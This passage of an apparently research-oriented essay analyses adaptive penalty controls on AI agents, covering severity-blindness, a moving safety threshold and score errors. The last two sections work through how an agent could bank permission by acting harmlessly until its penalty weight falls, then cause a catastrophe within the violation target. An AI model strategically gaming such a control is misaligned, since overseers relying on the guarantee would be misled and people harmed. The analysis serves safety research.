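The rewards are better evidence of the scores' quality than the violation rates are, since good scores should let the agent keep more reward at the same violation rate. A run with meaningless scores and the same targets would show how much the real scores contributed. The violation rates also depend on the language model's labels, and a violation the model missed would not have raised λ.

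### Averages and catastrophes

A target of 1% permits about 100 harmful steps in 10,000, and the guarantee does not limit how bad each one is. If every harmful step has a loss of 1 and η is 0.1, burning down a factory raises λ by 0.099, the same as breaking a vase. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

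*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem "severity-blindness". Its method weights each violation by its severity, so worse violations produce larger corrections. In the factory example, a loss of 11 instead of 1 would raise λ by 1.099. This would make the agent much more careful, but only after the factory had burned down.

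Designers could set the target to zero. λ would then rise with every harmful step and never fall. With a threshold of 2 and η = 0.1, the agent could do harm at most 20 times if each harmful step has a loss of 1. But a mistaken report of harm or a temporary danger would also raise λ permanently.

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent must earn reward while keeping some cost below a limit, have studied a closely related rule. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues object that an agent can make up for an unsafe episode with an unusually safe one. They do not consider such an agent safe, so they count only the violations and give no credit for extra caution. For small environments, they present an algorithm whose total violation over K episodes grows roughly with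 √K, so the share of clearly unsafe episodes shrinks as K grows.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weight can also swing back and forth. A good average is then weak evidence about the single policy that designers deploy. The paper's remedy, which includes pulling the weight slightly toward zero at every update, reduced the swings in a synthetic test. Neither study used an AUP penalty, so it is unclear how well these remedies would work with one.

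### A threshold that moves

Overman and Bayati show that a λ of B/κ is always enough to prevent harm. Here B is the most that any action gains over the baseline on the primary task, and κ is the smallest total change in the auxiliary scores that any harmful action causes.

If B is 1 and κ is 0.5, the limit is 2. If the agent becomes more capable and can gain 3 from a harmful action with the same effect on the scores, the limit rises to 6. With a target of 10% and η = 0.1, an agent whose λ had settled at 2 could take that action 45 times in a row before λ reached 6.

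The limit also rises when the scores barely distinguish harmful actions from the baseline. If κ falls to 0.1 for this reason, the limit is 10 even though the agent gains no more than before. Both the action's score and the baseline's score can be wrong, so their errors can add up. If the true κ is 0.5 and each score can be off by up to 0.2, only 0.1 of the difference is certain to remain. If each can be off by 0.25, the formula no longer gives a limit.

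### Saving up permission to do harm

Because harmless steps lower λ, a long safe period leaves the agent less restrained. Suppose no harmful action is available for 1,000 steps and λ falls from 2 to −8. A negative λ rewards the agent for changing the auxiliary scores. If the harmful action with the threshold of 2 then becomes available, the agent takes it 112 times in a row. In one of their experiments, Overman and Bayati keep λ from falling below zero. Here, that floor would reduce the 112 harmful actions to 23. The guarantee would still hold, because the floor can only make the agent more cautious.

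An agent might also produce such a period deliberately. The agent in the paper picks the best action at each step and does not plan around future values of λ, but a more farsighted one could. In an invented example, two harmful actions are always available, each with a loss of 1:

| Action | Gain over baseline | Change in auxiliary scores | Agent prefers it to the baseline when |
|---|---|---|---|
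| Small harm | 0.9 | 0.5 | λ is below 1.8 |
| Catastrophe | 30 | 20 | λ is below 1.5 |

Let λ start at 1.8, with a target of 10% and η = 0.1. A shortsighted agent does the small harm whenever λ drops to 1.79, which raises λ to 1.88. It never causes the catastrophe, because λ never gets near 1.5. In 32 steps it does the small harm four times, for a total gain of 3.6 before penalties and 0.02 after them.

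A farsighted agent passes up every small harm. After 31 harmless steps, λ is 1.49. At the next step the agent causes the catastrophe, gaining 30 before the penalty is subtracted and 0.2 afterward. Only one of its 32 steps was harmful, a rate of about 3%, which is well within the target.
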